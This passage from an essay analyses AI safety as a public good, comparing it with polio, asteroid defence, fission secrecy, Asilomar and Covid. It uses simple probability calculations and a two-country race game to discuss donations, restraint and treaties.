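| Polio vaccine, 1938 | Single best effort | Case reports | A virus | Not yet | Slightly | Yes | Little |
| Asteroids, 1995 | Single best effort | Craters and surveys | Asteroids | Partly | Only as one of billions | Not after the largest impacts | Perhaps 20 full-time astronomers |
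| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Weakest link | Judgement | Governments that wanted the weapons | Partly | Only as one of billions | Unlikely | Almost none |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Mutual restraint | Judgement | Biologists' own experiments | Partly | Yes, for laboratory staff | Perhaps not | Leading scientists in the field |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Aggregate effort | Counts of deaths | A virus | Partly | Yes, directly | Yes | Several per cent of GDP |
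| AI, 2026 | Single best effort and mutual restraint | Judgement | Companies and governments that hope to gain | Not for superintelligent machines | Only as one of billions | Perhaps not | Probably more than 1,000 full-time workers |

The most useful comparison depends on the question. Choosing the row with the most matches would be counting similarities again. Someone who wants to know whether a pause would hold can learn from fission and Asilomar and ignore the sea. The early polio campaign is more useful for a question about funding research before anyone has a remedy.

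People can calculate a budget for a danger with a long record, as van Dantzig did. When the probability is a matter of judgement, uncertainty does not make it small, though many people feel entitled to ignore it. Suppose a donor thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, and a gift would remove a fixed fraction of whatever risk there is. She should value the gift as if the risk were the average, about 2.5 per cent. She also has more reason than a Dutch engineer to pay for better estimates.

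It matters who creates the danger, because people, unlike the sea, respond to safety measures. Suppose safety research would lower the risk from a new AI system by 30 per cent, but the company feels reassured and releases a more ambitious system that is 20 per cent riskier. The remaining risk is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of the original, a reduction of 16 per cent, or about half of what was expected. Companies also have money to oppose rules that would cost them profits. But if a company creates a danger and expects to profit from it, a government can reasonably make the company pay before asking the public for equal shares.

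A donor can buy a certain number of vaccine doses when the remedy is known, but otherwise her gift pays for research that may find nothing. The dimes people sent for polio research paid for work that produced a vaccine, and a trial could confirm that it worked. No trial can yet confirm that a method of controlling a superintelligent machine works, so a donor has to judge the researchers and their plans, and can expect more of her gifts to fail.

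Whether a contribution protects the giver mainly affects how to interpret the amount people gave. People gave up more during Covid, when their sacrifices also protected them, than they would for a benefit spread over the whole world. Disarmament work may have been worth more than the low giving to it suggests.

The lack of a second chance changes when to contribute. If each attempt to solve a problem has a 30 per cent chance of success, and people can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

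1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, being able to try again raises the overall chance, but with only one attempt it stays at 30 per cent. A donor to disease campaigns might have lost little by waiting to see which ones worked. When the first failure could rule out another attempt, people have to act beforehand, when they know least about what will help.

A comparison is more informative when a similar amount of effort was already under way in both cases, so the same case can be informative at one date and misleading at another. Someone deciding in 2006 whether to work on AI could have learned more from a physicist who worried about nuclear weapons in 1939, when very few others did, than from a disarmament marcher in 1983. The physicist is a less exact match in 2026, when many more people work on AI safety.

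### AI safety as a public good

Whether money can help depends on the kind of public good. Grace used Barrett's scheme to sort the main parts of AI safety, assuming that governments would lead the development of superintelligent machines. She noted that technology companies were leading it in 2016, and they still are.

She classed the technical problems, such as giving a machine the right values and keeping it under control, as a single best effort good like asteroid defence, which one country might supply for its own sake. She therefore expected governments to make a substantial attempt to solve them, but only "if race dynamics were not present". She still thought extra work in advance would be very valuable.

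Her qualification is important because the comparison with asteroids has a critical difference. Once a country has pushed an asteroid aside, everyone is safe, whatever other countries do. A method for building a safe machine protects people only if everyone who builds such a machine uses it. Suppose there are five developers and each is 90 per cent likely to use the method. The chance that all of them do is

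0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Finding the method is a single-best-effort good, but using it can be a weakest-link good. A donor could help pay for an excellent solution that the least careful developer then ignores.

Grace classed two other parts of the problem as mutual restraint. Countries would have to refrain from using superintelligent machines to benefit only themselves or their leaders' allies, and from racing each other, since a government that fears a rival's success may put speed ahead of safety. In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint needs agreement and enforcement but no shared funding.

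A simple game shows why money alone doesn't buy restraint. Two countries each decide whether to race, and the invented numbers show how good each result is for one of them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival will race, holding back is better when

10(1 − p) > 8(1 − p) + 2p

which means that p must be below 1/2. Each country wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. A donation to safety research does nothing for that trust, but inspections might, and so might evidence about what the rival is really doing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, p is lower than many Americans assume.

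If a country values winning alone at 12 instead of 8, it will race whatever its rival does, and only enforcement can stop it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a very high value for winning. They reply that the rival may get there first, the competition may lead to war, and humans may lose control of the machines. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third means that even the winner could lose everything. A government that accepts this has reason to value winning alone at closer to 8 than 12.

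Grace suggests norms as well as treaties. Since 1945 no country has used a nuclear weapon in war, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage. She attributes this to a strong taboo, which arose partly because governments understood how terrible a nuclear war would be. She hopes that a similar understanding of superintelligent machines could support a taboo against building them unsafely or keeping their benefits for a few. One weakness of the comparison is that a rival's skipped safety test may be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

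Companies make restraint harder than in Grace's scenario because there are more of them to persuade, but easier because a government can impose the same rules on every company in its territory, as a water board did with its farmers. The problem between countries is the one she described.

Money can still help with restraint indirectly, by paying for ways to verify an agreement, talks between scientists of rival countries, or a campaign that presses a government to negotiate. But money can't buy much of what restraint requires. An engineer who refuses to skip a safety test, or a voter who supports a treaty that might end their country's lead, may contribute more than most donors, but a count of donations would miss both contributions.
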